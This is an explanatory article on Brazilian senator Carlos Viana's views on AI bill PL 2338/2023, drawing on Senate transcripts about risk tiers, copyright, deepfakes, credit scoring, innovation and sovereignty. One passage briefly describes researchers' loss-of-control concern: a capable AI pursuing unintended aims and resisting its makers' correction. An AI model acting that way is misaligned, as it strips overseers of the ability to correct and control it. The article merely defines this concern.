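# Carlos Viana's public statements on AI regulation, innovation and Brazil's digital sovereignty

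## Who is Carlos Viana, and what was his part in Brazil's AI bill?

Carlos Viana (born 1963) is a Brazilian journalist and politician who has represented the state of Minas Gerais in the Federal Senate since 1 February 2019. From August 2023 to December 2024 he chaired the temporary Senate committee that examined PL 2338/2023, a bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. It is not yet law because the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has not voted on it.

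Before entering politics, Viana worked for years as a reporter and presenter at TV Alterosa, Record Minas, the radio station Itatiaia and other outlets in Minas Gerais, according to *Carlos Viana ao Senado*, a candidate profile in the newspaper Estado de Minas (Moyen, 2026). He won his Senate seat in 2018, then ran unsuccessfully for governor of the state in 2022 and for mayor of its capital, Belo Horizonte, in 2024. He has changed party several times. He belonged to Podemos while he chaired the AI committee, and in 2026 he returned to the PSD, his party at the start of his term, to seek re-election. He lost on 4 October 2026, finishing third of sixteen candidates for the state's two seats. The final count gave him 17.46% of the vote, behind Domingos Sávio with 24.21% and Marília Campos with 19.44% (Peixoto, 2026, *Senado*). As of December 2026 he is still a senator, and his term ends early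 in 2027.

### The chair, the author and the rapporteur

The Brazilian press names three senators whenever it covers the bill, and each had a different role. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate and, like Viana, from Minas Gerais, introduced the bill and is its author. Eduardo Gomes, of Tocantins, was the rapporteur, the legislator who studies a bill for the committee, recommends which amendments to accept and writes the text that members vote on. Gomes replaced Pacheco's version with a full rewrite, known in Brazil as a substitute text (*substitutivo*). Viana chaired the committee. A Senate committee chair sets the agenda, calls meetings, decides who speaks, rules on points of order, puts texts to the vote or postpones them, and speaks for the committee to the rest of the Senate and to the press.

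Viana opened the committee's meeting of 24 April 2024, at which Gomes presented his preliminary text. According to the verbatim transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), Viana had the minutes approved and reported the committee's mail, which included a federal audit court ruling on risks to Brazil's AI strategy. He said that the committee existed to hear every sector of society, and that he and Gomes had agreed to leave the preliminary text open for public comment before any vote. He then gave the floor to the visiting deputies, and finally to Gomes, who read the report.

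The chair's rulings could affect the bill's progress. On 28 November 2024, the committee had two requests from Senator Marcos Rogério, one to delay debate on the bill and one to delay the vote. The chair ruled both moot, and Gomes then read his revised report. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), the Senate's official file on the bill, records these events.

None of this gave Viana control over the wording. According to the same file, he submitted amendment 155 on 2 December 2024. Three days later his committee approved Gomes's report, which accepted 27 amendments in full and more than fifty in part, and rejected the rest, including Viana's. The text sent to the floor therefore lacked a change he had asked for, and it would be a mistake to read the bill as a statement of his opinions.

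Viana also shared the work of chairing the committee. The vice-chair, Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, says he presided over most of its public hearings. Gomes's remarks in the April transcript fit that account. He thanked Viana for giving the committee freedom to work and said that Viana, who was already campaigning for mayor of Belo Horizonte, had still found time to support the work that Gomes, Pontes and other senators were doing. Gomes was an ally and meant this as a compliment, but he was describing a chair who left much of the daily work to colleagues.

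### How the bill moved through the Senate

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The Senate's president sets up a commission of jurists to prepare a text on AI |
| May 2023 | Pacheco introduces PL 2338/2023, which takes up the jurists' draft |
| August 2023 | The Senate creates the AI committee (CTIA, from its Portuguese initials) |
| 24 April 2024 | Gomes presents his preliminary text |
| 9 July 2024 | The committee postpones its vote |
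| 5 December 2024 | The committee approves Gomes's substitute text |
| 10 December 2024 | The full Senate passes it |
| 17 March 2025 | The Senate sends the bill to the Chamber of Deputies |

The committee's founding request, which Viana read out in April 2024, gave it up to 120 days to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report and any new ones on the subject. It took about sixteen months, partly because of the volume of material. Ten bills were before it in April 2024, and senators had filed close to two hundred amendments by the time it voted. It also held many hearings. At one of the last, on 4 September 2024, it heard five speakers on self-regulation and good practice, including a vice-president of a technology industry council in Washington and a lawyer for Brazil's National Confederation of Industry.

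One of the ten bills, PL 21/2020, came from the Chamber of Deputies, where Eduardo Bismarck wrote it and Luisa Canziani was its rapporteur. Both attended the April meeting, as did a third deputy, Orlando Silva, who told the senators he hoped the two houses would agree on the Senate's text so that the Chamber could unite behind it. In December the Senate passed a single text and archived PL 21/2020 and six other bills. The Senado Federal file lists four senators who voted against the text: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Chamber has not reached the agreement Silva hoped for.

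### What the Senate passed

The bill regulates AI systems according to risk, with stricter rules for those that could do more harm. The European Union's 2024 AI Act works on the same principle and has a similar structure.

At the top are uses that the bill bans outright because it treats their risk as excessive. They include:

- systems that manipulate people by subliminal means, or exploit their vulnerabilities, in ways that cause harm
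- social scoring by public authorities, that is, ranking people by their behaviour or personality to decide what services they get
- predicting from someone's traits or past conduct whether that person will commit a crime
- autonomous weapons
- real-time facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions for police work such as finding missing people or recapturing fugitives

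The bill also creates a high-risk tier, below the banned uses. It covers AI that helps decide who gets a job, a university place or a public benefit, as well as AI used in medical diagnosis, the courts, critical infrastructure such as the power grid, and some other areas. Companies and public bodies may use these systems, but they have to assess the likely impact, keep records, test for errors and bias, and make sure a person can supervise. Most other systems are subject to light duties.

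The bill also gives people affected by AI systems the right to know when they are dealing with one, the right to privacy, and the right to protection from unlawful discrimination. When a high-risk system produces a decision about someone, that person may ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request a human review. For instance, someone rejected by a hiring program could demand to know the main reasons and have a person look at the application again.

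Copyright was among the most contested parts of the bill. A developer that trains a commercial AI system on protected works would have to disclose which works it used and pay the rights holders, who could also refuse permission. Research bodies, libraries, museums and schools would be exempt for non-commercial use.

The bill sets up a national system of AI supervision. Existing regulators remain in charge of their own sectors, and the data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinates them. Fines can reach 50 million reais per violation or 2% of a company group's revenue in Brazil.

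Drafts of the bill also referred to "information integrity", the idea that the law should protect the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information. Opponents feared that the phrase would let the state police speech, and it was central to the censorship dispute that Viana had to address as chair.

### Where the bill stands now

As of late November 2026 the bill was still in the Chamber. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that in June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote and said that progress depended on talks with the Senate first. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco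 Legal* (2026) criticised the delay for leaving companies in a regulatory vacuum while they had to meet strict demands from the electoral court for that year's campaign. On 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Leitão (2026) gives a less procedural explanation for the delay in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, a column of 23 November. According to Leitão, an organised group of deputies aligned with the large technology platforms keeps postponing the bill. They plan to delay the vote for as long as possible and, when that fails, to remove the bill's substance and leave matters such as risk classification and copyright to later regulation. That may well be right, but most of the column's evidence concerns a different bill, on competition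 in digital markets. For example, industry associations sent letters to deputies' offices asking them not to vote on that bill. Leitão's account of the AI bill is more an interpretation than a documented case, and it is compatible with Motta's reasons, since a rapporteur under pressure from several sides will also be slow to finish.

Under Brazil's constitution, a bill that the Chamber passes unchanged goes to the president to sign, while one that it amends returns to the Senate. Amendments look likely, given how long Ribeiro has been working on his own report. Viana will probably have no vote on them, because he will have left the Senate by the time the bill returns unless the Chamber acts within weeks. Pacheco is leaving too, and Chiodi (2026), in *Minas terá Senado renovado em 2027 após derrota de Viana*, reports that all the state's senators will be replaced, including Cleitinho, one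 of the four who opposed the bill.

### Where his views can be found

Viana's views on AI have to be pieced together from Senate transcripts, news agency and press reports, and interviews. Most of these sources date from his time as chair.

The transcripts are the best of these sources. Senate stenographers record each speaker's name, party and state, and note who is presiding and which remarks were made away from the microphone. Since Viana and Pontes took turns in the chair, those labels are the only safe way to tell who said what. The transcripts still need careful reading, because much of what a chair says is formulaic. When Viana reads out the committee's purpose at the start of a session, he is reciting the request that created the committee. His opinions appear in his less formal remarks before and after, and in his replies to colleagues.

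Viana's colleagues made two arguments at the April 2024 meeting that are easy to attribute to him. Gomes said that Congress would have to learn to write a "living law" (*lei viva*) that could change along with the technology. Pontes warned that Brazil would end up using other countries' technology if it failed to develop its own. Viana sympathised with both points and spoke about related subjects in his own terms.

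Press reports and interviews also include remarks he made outside the committee room, usually shortened and without the question that prompted them. They mention deepfakes and digital sovereignty. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to show something that never happened. Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to set its own rules for digital technology and avoid depending on foreign suppliers for it.

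AI does not seem to have been a large part of his re-election bid. In September 2026, Moyen listed Viana's causes as better public schools and the fight against crime.

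## Why does he say AI must be regulated, and which dangers does he name?

Viana made his fullest case for regulating AI on 11 June 2024, when he opened a debate on the bill in the Senate chamber. Gomes had published a revised text the previous Friday and expected the committee to vote on it the day after the debate. Viana called the session a chance for senators to learn about the subject before it reached them. His opening speech, recorded in the verbatim transcript, Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024), reads like a prepared text and is more formal and orderly than anything else he said that day.

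He began by saying that AI was already producing "immediate results" (*resultados imediatos*) in almost every part of life and that its use was spreading fast in business, health, advertising, the arts and science. Unfortunately, he said, people were so dazzled by the possibilities that they had lost sight of the risks, which made the committee's work more important.

### Work used without credit or payment

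Viana, a former journalist, started with copyright. He said developers had spent recent years training their systems on databases and other information without always taking care to track sources and authors. In his view, someone who writes a news report, an opinion piece or a research paper that is available online has a right to be credited as the source, and possibly to receive some of the earnings.

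Credit is lost because of how models are trained. A developer copies an enormous amount of text, and a program gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word. Those numbers normally hold no record of which article contributed what. A chatbot can then give readers the substance of a reporter's investigation without naming the reporter or sending readers to the newspaper's site, where the newspaper would have earned money. Viana's version of the right is broader than the usual legal one, because he spoke of recognition as the source of *information*, while copyright generally protects an author's wording and not the facts.

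The bill's duties to disclose and pay for protected works address Viana's complaint about money better than his complaint about credit, since disclosure does not put an author's name beside a chatbot's answer. In June, even the payment was uncertain. Dalton Morato, who spoke for book publishers, pointed out that the text left the terms to a supervised trial scheme with no start date. He also objected that any non-profit organisation could mine works freely, whether or not it did research. Marcelo Almeida of Abes, the software companies' association, wanted to leave the matter to existing copyright law and feared that the new articles would harm the translation software that brings books to more readers.

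In December, Gomes rejected amendments from Senator Marcos Rogério that would have removed the copyright articles. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, describe that dispute and the text the committee approved. They write for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that campaigned for the bill.

### Deepfakes

Viana presented deepfakes as an abuse of the same generative systems. He said people can no longer trust video and audio blindly, because it is relatively easy to use footage of public figures to produce false interviews and statements. He called this "much more dangerous" (*muito mais perigoso*) than the fake news that had troubled Brazil for some time.

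Public figures are easy targets because there is so much footage of them. A model can learn from hours of a senator's speeches how the voice sounds and how the mouth moves, then generate the voice saying a new sentence and fit the lips to it. A false video may be more dangerous than a written lie because viewers seem to witness the event themselves, while readers of a false article still have to trust the writer. But Viana gave no case or figure to support calling it "much more dangerous", so this is a judgment. He also didn't mention that once nobody trusts recordings, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake.

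João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, told the same session that the bill was "timid" (*tímido*) because it did not deal with deepfakes directly. He said deepfakes could harm private individuals too. Rony Vainzof, a lawyer advising São Paulo's commerce federation, agreed that unlawful deepfakes needed rules but preferred narrow ones, like those the electoral court had made for elections.

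According to Zanatta and Rielli, the text approved in December requires AI systems that produce synthetic content to attach an identifier so that others can check the content's authenticity or origin. The duty depends on what is technically possible and on later regulation. It should help with companies that obey the law, but someone who forges an interview to ruin a candidate will look for a tool that leaves the identifier out.

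### Loans, health plans and what a system can infer

Viana also worried about AI's capacity to "devour" (*devorar*) huge quantities of data and find connections in them. He said people might struggle to get a loan if the AI discovers that their relatives are in default, or to buy a health plan if their parents have certain illnesses. He put both examples under data security, alongside fraud, although neither involves stolen data.

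Suppose, for example, that 10% of a bank's borrowers default, but 20% of those with a relative in default do. A model trained on past loans will pick up the difference and give a worse score to everyone with such a relative. The bank will lose less money, but four in five of the people marked down would have repaid, and they can do nothing about their relative's default. This can happen even if nobody designs the model to consider family ties, because a shared address or surname may be enough to reveal them.

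Health plans work in a similar way. Many illnesses run in families, so a parent's diagnosis raises the expected cost of covering the child, and an insurer might infer the diagnosis from other records, such as purchases of medicine. At a hearing that Gomes chaired in October 2023, Lucas Borges de Carvalho of the data protection authority had told the committee that combining non-personal data with other information can reveal personal facts (transcript in Senado Federal, *7ª*, 2023).

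Viana's loan example does not fit the bill well. On the day he used it, the text before the Senate left credit analysis off the high-risk list, and Marcos Barbosa Pinto, the finance ministry's secretary for economic reforms, praised the omission. Pinto said consumer loans cost about 10% a year in Europe and 10% a month in Brazil, so a refusal in Brazil may spare the borrower a ruinous debt. He also said new lenders needed algorithms to compete with big banks that hold decades of customer records. He accepted that algorithms tend to discriminate by sex and race, and was open to an adjustment on that point.

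Estela Aranha, a lawyer on the UN's AI advisory body, answered that credit scoring reinforces existing inequality through criteria that look neutral. She proposed requiring lenders to test their systems for discrimination even if credit stayed off the high-risk list. Viana thanked them both and took no side.

Barbosa Pinto's argument does not really answer Viana's example. Refusing someone a loan at a ruinous rate may well be kind, but the reason should be the rate or the applicant's own debts, not a cousin's.

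As Zanatta and Rielli set it out, the high-risk list in the December text covers systems that determine access to private and public services "deemed essential", but does not mention loans or health plans. If regulators count these as essential, or add them to the list later, a rejected applicant gains the rights that come with high-risk systems. Otherwise the applicant has the bill's general protection against abusive discrimination, including through apparently neutral criteria, and the right under existing data protection law to request a review of automated decisions. A court would have to decide whether marking someone down for a relative's debts is abusive.

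### Decisions left entirely to machines

The last danger Viana named in the speech was handing some kinds of decisions over to AI completely. He did not say which kinds. He added that, in an extreme situation, this could make science-fiction stories about intelligent machines destroying human lives come true.

In that sentence, Viana was talking about people handing over decisions, which differs from the loss of control that researchers who fear an AI catastrophe usually have in mind. In a loss of control, a very capable system pursues aims its makers did not intend and resists their attempts to correct it. Viana said nothing about a machine's aims or about how likely the extreme case was, and he did not return to it in the speech.

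At a hearing Viana chaired on 3 July 2024, Edson Amaro Júnior, a professor of medicine at the University of São Paulo, listed an "existential" challenge among the problems he saw. Amaro said it might not be an immediate concern, but AI could seduce people into delegating decisions that the rules reserve for humans. Viana could have said more at this point, but the transcript, Senado Federal's *19ª* (2024), shows him thanking Amaro, picking out his proposals on evaluation and moving on to the next speaker.

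There is more evidence for the everyday version of the danger. A clerk who takes a program's advice may notice that it has confused two people with the same name. Without the clerk, the mistake takes effect at once and recurs in every similar case. But human involvement does not always prevent harm. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates a project that monitors facial recognition in Brazil, told the June session of 17 wrongful detentions linked to the technology, most of them of black people. Viana replied that "we agree fully" (*concordamos plenamente*) with the points Nunes had raised about technology that makes the country fairer, but he did not go as far as endorsing Nunes's objection to the bill's exceptions for police.

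Viana was more specific about AI in the courts. He considered it one of "our main concerns" (*principais preocupações nossas*), so he gave extra time to Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the judiciary. Bandeira described a system in which the judge would enter whether to accept each argument, who should win and how large any fine should be, and the software would then draft a matching ruling. The judge would still decide the case but would spend less time searching and writing.

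The bill's ban on autonomous weapons is the provision closest to Viana's extreme case of machines that kill. Gomes announced at the June session that the bill now banned all lethal autonomous weapons. However, its protections for ordinary decisions later became weaker. The June text gave people a right to human participation in decisions by any AI system, regardless of risk. Vainzof asked for this right to be removed, arguing that it would make most low-risk systems almost unworkable. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the December text no longer contains that broader right.

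### From the dangers to a law

Viana concluded that AI needs regulation "for these and other reasons" (*por essas e outras razões*), and that the focus should be the well-being of the people it affects, not mere productivity gains. He said people must remain central "at any cost" (*a qualquer custo*) because they have rights, values and forms of expression that technology must not degrade.

The idea was already in the bill, which lists the centrality of the human being among its foundations. Viana also qualified it almost at once, rejecting hostility to technology and calling for a balance with progress, so "at any cost" is best read as emphasis. The principle does set an order of priority. If a scoring system saves a bank money but wrongs an applicant, the saving is not enough to justify the wrong. Barbosa Pinto began instead with Brazil's stagnant productivity and presented AI as a great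 opportunity to raise it, although he too wanted protection against errors and discrimination.

Viana's list of harms shows that something is wrong, but not that Brazil needs a new law to deal with it. Vainzof raised this at the same session when he asked what existing law failed to cover. In his view, data protection law already dealt with discriminatory uses of personal data, and consumer law and the civil code dealt with AI's errors. He made exceptions for copyright and deepfakes, so he agreed with Viana about half the list.

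The best reply had come earlier that day from Ana Frazão, a law professor at the University of Brasília. She said that people often do not know a system has classified them, so they cannot defend their rights. Viana did not make this argument himself, but his example of the loan applicant illustrates it. If the applicant never learns that the bank refused the loan because of a relative's debts, a right to challenge discrimination is of little use. This is a strong argument for a duty to explain such decisions, and it is regrettable that the bill does not clearly extend that duty to loans.

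### What he said on other occasions

The June speech goes much further than his earlier remarks. According to Senado Federal's *2ª* (2023), the transcript of the committee's second meeting, on 12 September 2023 he mentioned only the risks to data protection and of discrimination, and did so to say that developers themselves were keen to prevent both. According to Senado Federal's transcript of the 24 April 2024 meeting, he wanted the law to be clear about privacy, prejudice and "every kind of discrimination" (*todo tipo de discriminação*). He also compared AI law to environmental law, which in his view always arrives late because industry has already moved on to new chemicals and products.

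In June 2024, Viana added copyright, deepfakes and full automation to the dangers he named, but he hardly mentioned discrimination anymore. His loan and health-plan examples involve unfair treatment because of a person's family, not their race or sex. He may have learned from the hearings, which by his count had brought in almost 70 specialists. The change of audience probably mattered too, since he was reassuring an industry in 2023 and explaining to senators why they should act in June 2024.

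Viana discussed jobs only later in the session, after Brant mentioned them. He said that Brazil's public schools had failed to prepare enough people to develop AI and soften its effect on the economy, and that training them would be a great challenge for this government and especially the next. The bill could do little about education. Zanatta and Rielli report that Gomes reduced the bill's protections for workers that November by removing provisions on mass layoffs at the request of the National Confederation of Industry.

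At the hearing of 3 July 2024, he also gave public demand as a reason to regulate. Citing polls he did not name, he said more than seven in ten Brazilians thought AI needed its own laws.

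## How does he answer the objection that regulation would hold back innovation, and what does he mean by sovereignty?

Viana's general answer is that Brazil can protect people from AI without giving up its benefits, and that the law has to balance the two. In his opening speech of 11 June 2024, after listing AI's dangers, he rejected Luddism (*ludismo*), by which he meant refusing technological progress outright. He called this an "almost childish" (*quase infantil*) failure to see that society has to evolve. According to Senado Federal's transcript, he said the challenge was to find the "point of balance" (*ponto de equilíbrio*) between advancing as a society and respecting human and social rights.

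Hardly anyone in the debate was a Luddite, though. The senators who objected to the bill wanted more AI in Brazil and fewer rules. Viana's remark may have reassured them about his attitude to technology, but it didn't show how much regulation he would consider too much. He had been slightly more concrete on 24 April. In Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), he says that developers need the freedom to make AI grow in Brazil. He adds that there is no point in a law that would put the field in a plaster cast (*engesse*), since today's terms will be out of date in three or five years.

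### The exchange with Izalci Lucas

Viana had to defend this balance on 9 July 2024, after telling the committee it would not vote that day. On 18 June he had promised a vote before the July recess, according to the Senado Federal's transcript. Izalci Lucas, a senator for the Federal District who led the parliamentary caucus for science and technology, congratulated him on the delay and asked for more time.

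Izalci agreed with a report by the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) that the bill would create difficulties for innovation. He argued that the young people who build start-ups could do the same work online from other countries. Brazil, he said, was already far behind for lack of investment and would lose its chance to catch up. He also asked why the Senate was in such a hurry when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy, had spent five years on the subject.

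Viana said he agreed with Izalci, but then conceded very little. According to Senado Federal's transcript, he said that the various sectors would try to control the bill if senators let them. Of ten points that "this confederation" had presented, nine had been met, and now the tenth was becoming a controversy. The committee would sometimes have to displease one sector or another in the country's interest. But would it delay research? "No way!" (*De maneira nenhuma!*)

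The two men then began interrupting each other. Izalci said that nobody should regulate a field without really listening to the people in it. Viana replied that every sector had been heard, and Izalci answered that they had not been heeded. When Izalci returned to the OECD, which he now said had spent "five, ten years" on the matter, Viana said only that "they are the OECD" (*eles são a OCDE*). He added that the law might need revising in two years. Izalci said that at this rate it would need revising the following week.

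Viana's reply about the OECD is his weakest. A better reply would have been that the OECD's 2019 AI principles are non-binding recommendations that dozens of governments had to agree on, so they are a poor guide to how long one parliament should take over a law. The Senate had hardly rushed either. Gomes told the same meeting that its work on AI had lasted 887 days, counting from February 2022 and including the jurists' commission.

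Viana's claim that the committee had listened to industry is better supported. Senado Federal's list of speakers at one of its hearings includes a start-up founder, a CNI representative, a director of the software companies' association and the chairman of the Brazilian AI association's board.

### Nine points out of ten

Viana did not list the ten points or name the confederation, although he was answering a senator who had just cited the CNI. Gomes gave the same count later in the meeting and complained that the remaining point had led to a note criticising all of the committee's work. But he and Viana had spent part of that morning going through the disputed points together, so his count is hardly independent confirmation. Counting the points also gives each one equal weight. If nine concern wording and the tenth decides which products need a costly assessment, a company may reasonably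 oppose the whole text.

The changes Gomes made before the December vote suggest that industry still had a lot to ask for in July. The July text required companies to do a preliminary assessment of which risk category their system belonged to. By 5 December, this had become only good practice, according to Senado Federal's transcript of the vote. Companies would still have to study how a high-risk system might affect people's rights, but Gomes removed requirements he now considered excessive, partly in response to an amendment from Izalci. He also took the systems used by internet platforms off the high-risk list. Izalci thanked him for accepting ten amendments and said his worries about restricting innovation had been dealt with.

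The CNI's position by then is less clear. Brasil de Fato reported in the days before the vote that the confederation was still resisting the bill, as were Google and Meta. On 5 December Gomes thanked the CNI for its support and said it had "indicated convergence" (*indicou convergência*) with the text while making some recommendations. Both accounts may be accurate, since Gomes revised the text again on 3 December, but he also had an interest in presenting a lukewarm response as support.

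Industry did not get everything it wanted. In Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), dated 3 December, business groups set out their objections to the copyright rules for the committee's senators and presented the matter as one of national competitiveness. On the same day, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supported Gomes's text of 28 November as an attempt to balance innovation and rights, despite its losses for workers, but described the activity of powerful industry sectors as extremely worrying. Viana's complaint that sectors wanted to control the bill therefore had some basis, and Gomes made several of his largest concessions to business only after Viana had said that nine in ten points were settled.

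### Research and start-ups

The drafts of the bill support Viana's promise on research fairly well. Gomes's preliminary text of April 2024 already exempted systems still under development in a controlled environment, as well as free and open software, provided they were not high-risk. It also added a chapter on public investment in research and education, for which Gomes thanked the CNI. In December he refused to widen the exemptions because he thought the text already covered scientific research and development broadly enough.

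Izalci, however, was talking about companies with products to sell, and the exemption for systems under development ends when the product reaches the market. Suppose that documenting and testing a high-risk system costs 200,000 reais. That is 10% of yearly revenue for a start-up that earns 2 million reais, but 0.02% for a company that earns 1 billion. Gomes said in April that small and medium-sized companies should have a simplified regime for this reason, but Viana did not mention this to Izalci.

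The threat to leave the country is less convincing. If the rules apply to AI used in Brazil, a start-up that moves to Lisbon will gain little unless most of its customers are outside Brazil. In May 2024 the software companies' association published a business forum's comments on the preliminary text (ABES, 2024). The forum mentioned the flight of talent and start-ups as a risk, but connected it with Brazil's position in international AI rankings, 35th in one and 16th in another, when its economy was the world's ninth largest. Brazil had no AI law at the time, so AI regulation cannot explain those rankings. A bad law could still make things worse, but neither senator estimated how much.

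### A law to revise in two years

The text the committee approved provides for the kind of revision Viana mentioned. Article 78, which Gomes added in December, requires the national system of AI supervision to produce periodic studies and opinions on whether the law needs improvement, though Congress would be free to ignore them. The list of high-risk uses is also open, so regulators can add to it without a new law. Gomes argued that a closed list would soon become outdated and would give an unfair advantage to companies whose equally risky uses were not on it. In return, he strengthened the regulators' duty to give reasons when they add a use.

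Frequent revision limits the harm from mistakes, but it also makes the rules harder to predict. A company planning a product for the next five years may prefer a mediocre rule that stays the same to a good one that could change in two. Viana said on 5 December that creative companies needed "freedom and legal certainty" (*liberdade e segurança jurídica*), but he never explained how a law he expected to rewrite so soon could provide that certainty. Pontes had suggested a possible way in April, proposing that the law establish what will still be valid in ten years, such as the protection of individuals, and leave the technical analysis of risk open to constant review.

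Events have overtaken the timetable anyway: two years after Viana's remark, there was still no law to revise.

### Sovereignty as the right to decide

During the exchange with Izalci, Viana said that "we have to vote for the country's sovereignty" (*nós temos que votar pela soberania do país*). He meant the authority of elected representatives, which he saw as threatened by lobbies, including a Brazilian one, rather than Brazil's independence from foreign technology companies. He had just said that senators must take the decisions because the various sectors would otherwise try to control the bill. Shortly afterwards he called the outcome "our sovereign decision" (*uma decisão soberana nossa*) over the sectors of the economy, which would have to respect it.

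Gomes later applied a similar principle to the bodies that would enforce the law. In December he rejected an amendment to give business confederations seats in the AI supervision system, arguing that the system exists to coordinate public bodies, not to represent sectors.

This argument clearly does not fully answer Izalci, who was also elected and told Viana twice that he was speaking as a senator. If the Senate is sovereign over industry, a senator is free to conclude that industry is right. Viana's principle is about who should decide, so it does not resolve whether the bill would harm start-ups.

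Digital sovereignty more often concerns dependence on foreign suppliers. Senator Fernando Dueire presented a report on this subject to the Science and Technology Committee on 11 December 2024. Brazil imported semiconductors worth 4.77 billion dollars in 2022, and Dueire cited an industry study that found the chip shortage had reduced the country's car production by 250,000 that year. He recommended a national fund for the industry and continued support for Ceitec, a state-owned chip company that an earlier government had tried to close. He argued that this would make Brazil more resilient to foreign shocks, and explicitly rejected self-sufficiency as a goal.

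### Data centres, chips and engineers

Viana was presiding over that meeting, held the day after the Senate passed the AI bill, and was saying goodbye after two years as chair of the Science and Technology Committee. His remarks there are the closest he came to the usual sense of digital sovereignty, although he did not use the term. According to Senado Federal's transcript, he said that Brazil could become the great "granary" (*celeiro*) where the world's AI systems are stored. He said that the country had energy and no earthquakes, and that trillions in investment were at stake, but he did not name a currency or a source.

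He had already tried to write this idea into the bill with amendment 155, which proposed free-trade zones for AI data centres. Gomes rejected it because companies in such zones could import equipment tax-free, which might discourage Brazilian manufacturers.

Both men could claim to be defending Brazil's independence. A data centre in Brazil is subject to Brazilian courts and regulators, and its owner has to buy electricity and hire people locally. But if a foreign company owns the centre and fills it with foreign processors, Brazil still depends on that company. Gomes's objection makes sense for equipment that local firms could supply, such as cooling and power systems, but it is weaker for advanced AI processors, because Brazil has no manufacturers of those to protect.

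Viana also attacked the attempt to close Ceitec, which he said could be one of the world's main producers of semiconductors. The figures in Dueire's report make that very hard to believe. In 2019 the company had net sales of 7.8 million reais and received 66 million in subsidies. Pontes, who also wanted to save Ceitec, told the meeting that it designs and packages chips using imported wafers, the thin discs that manufacturers cut into chips.

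Viana was more persuasive on the loss of skilled workers. He described a helicopter factory in southern Minas Gerais that cannot keep the professionals it trains, and a secondary school whose solar-energy technicians leave with contracts from foreign companies. He said India had lost engineers to Silicon Valley in the same way, but many later returned and built companies that serve the American and British economies. This explanation for the loss of talent has nothing to do with AI regulation, and it would have helped him against Izalci five months earlier.

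His remedy was closer ties with the United States, Europe, India and Israel, and he criticised Brazil's foreign policy for moving towards Iran. He seems to have been comfortable with foreign technology as long as it came from countries he considered allies and brought skilled work to Brazil. The July version of the bill approached dependence differently, by having the state preferably use AI in free and open formats, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). Viana did not mention this to Izalci or in his farewell speech.

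### Comparisons with other countries

Viana usually mentioned foreign laws to argue that Brazil had to act. On 9 July he said that the most developed nations were "all" creating rules for AI and that Brazil could not shirk the same responsibility. On 11 June he said the aim was "one of the most modern laws" (*uma das leis mais modernas*). In April he had gone further and promised a model for the world, citing Brazil's law against money laundering and terrorist financing, which he said was considered the best among all developed countries.

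Viana kept these comparisons general and did not name the EU AI Act in his opening speech of 11 June or in his remarks of 24 April, 9 July, 5 December and 11 December. Gomes said in April that the text combined the British approach, President Biden's executive order and the European rules. On 9 July Izalci said that Britain, Japan, the United States, Singapore and Europe regulate the uses of AI, whereas he thought the bill regulated the technology itself. Marcos Rogério asked the committee to take guidance from free and democratic countries, without naming any.

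Viana's "all" is true only in a loose sense. In July 2024 the EU had just adopted its AI Act, but the United States had no general AI statute, and Britain was relying mainly on its existing regulators. These examples support having some rules, but they do not show that a country needs a single broad law like the one the committee was about to vote on.

The European Act is the closest comparison, and it weakens Izalci's argument because both texts impose their heaviest duties on particular uses of AI. The Brazilian bill has milder penalties, with fines of up to 2% of revenue in Brazil, compared with up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover under the Act. The bill is stricter on copyright, since the Act requires only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material, not payment.

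The European Act classes both of Viana's examples from June, scoring loan applicants and pricing health insurance, as high-risk uses. The Brazilian bill's list includes neither, which raises doubts about how modern the bill is.

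## How did he answer the charge of censorship, and how did he present the bill's approval?

The charge of censorship was vaguer than the objections about innovation, which could cite particular duties in the bill, and it owed much of its force to a dispute outside the bill. The Supreme Court had been investigating false news since 2019, and in 2024 it suspended the social network X for disobeying its orders. Senator Eduardo Girão attacked both the inquiry and the suspension in the Senate chamber on 5 December 2024 and said Brazil had had enough of "superagencies" (*superagências*) that try to decide what is true. According to Senado Federal's *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária* (2024), he did not mention the AI bill in that speech, although it was on the day's agenda. But a senator who already believed the courts were censoring people was likely to distrust a bill that promised to protect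 "information integrity".

### "Far from" fake news

On 18 June 2024 Viana raised the subject before any opponent did. According to Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he complained in his opening remarks that people kept bringing up matters outside the rapporteur's report, such as fake news. He said the report "stays far from" (*passa longe de*) such questions and deals only with the technical side, such as the risks of creating and using AI. Later in the meeting he added that nobody was talking about restricting freedom of opinion or any other freedom, and that this discussion might belong in other bills but not in this one.

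Gomes then read out the report, which supports only part of this. He had rejected one amendment that would have criminalized producing inauthentic content and another on content recommendation systems. But he had accepted a principle against AI systems meant to violate information integrity, a concept he attributed to the OECD and UNESCO and presented as a protection for free expression. He also included large platforms' recommendation systems among those that need more care, because they can skew political debate, and warned that synthetic video could affect elections.

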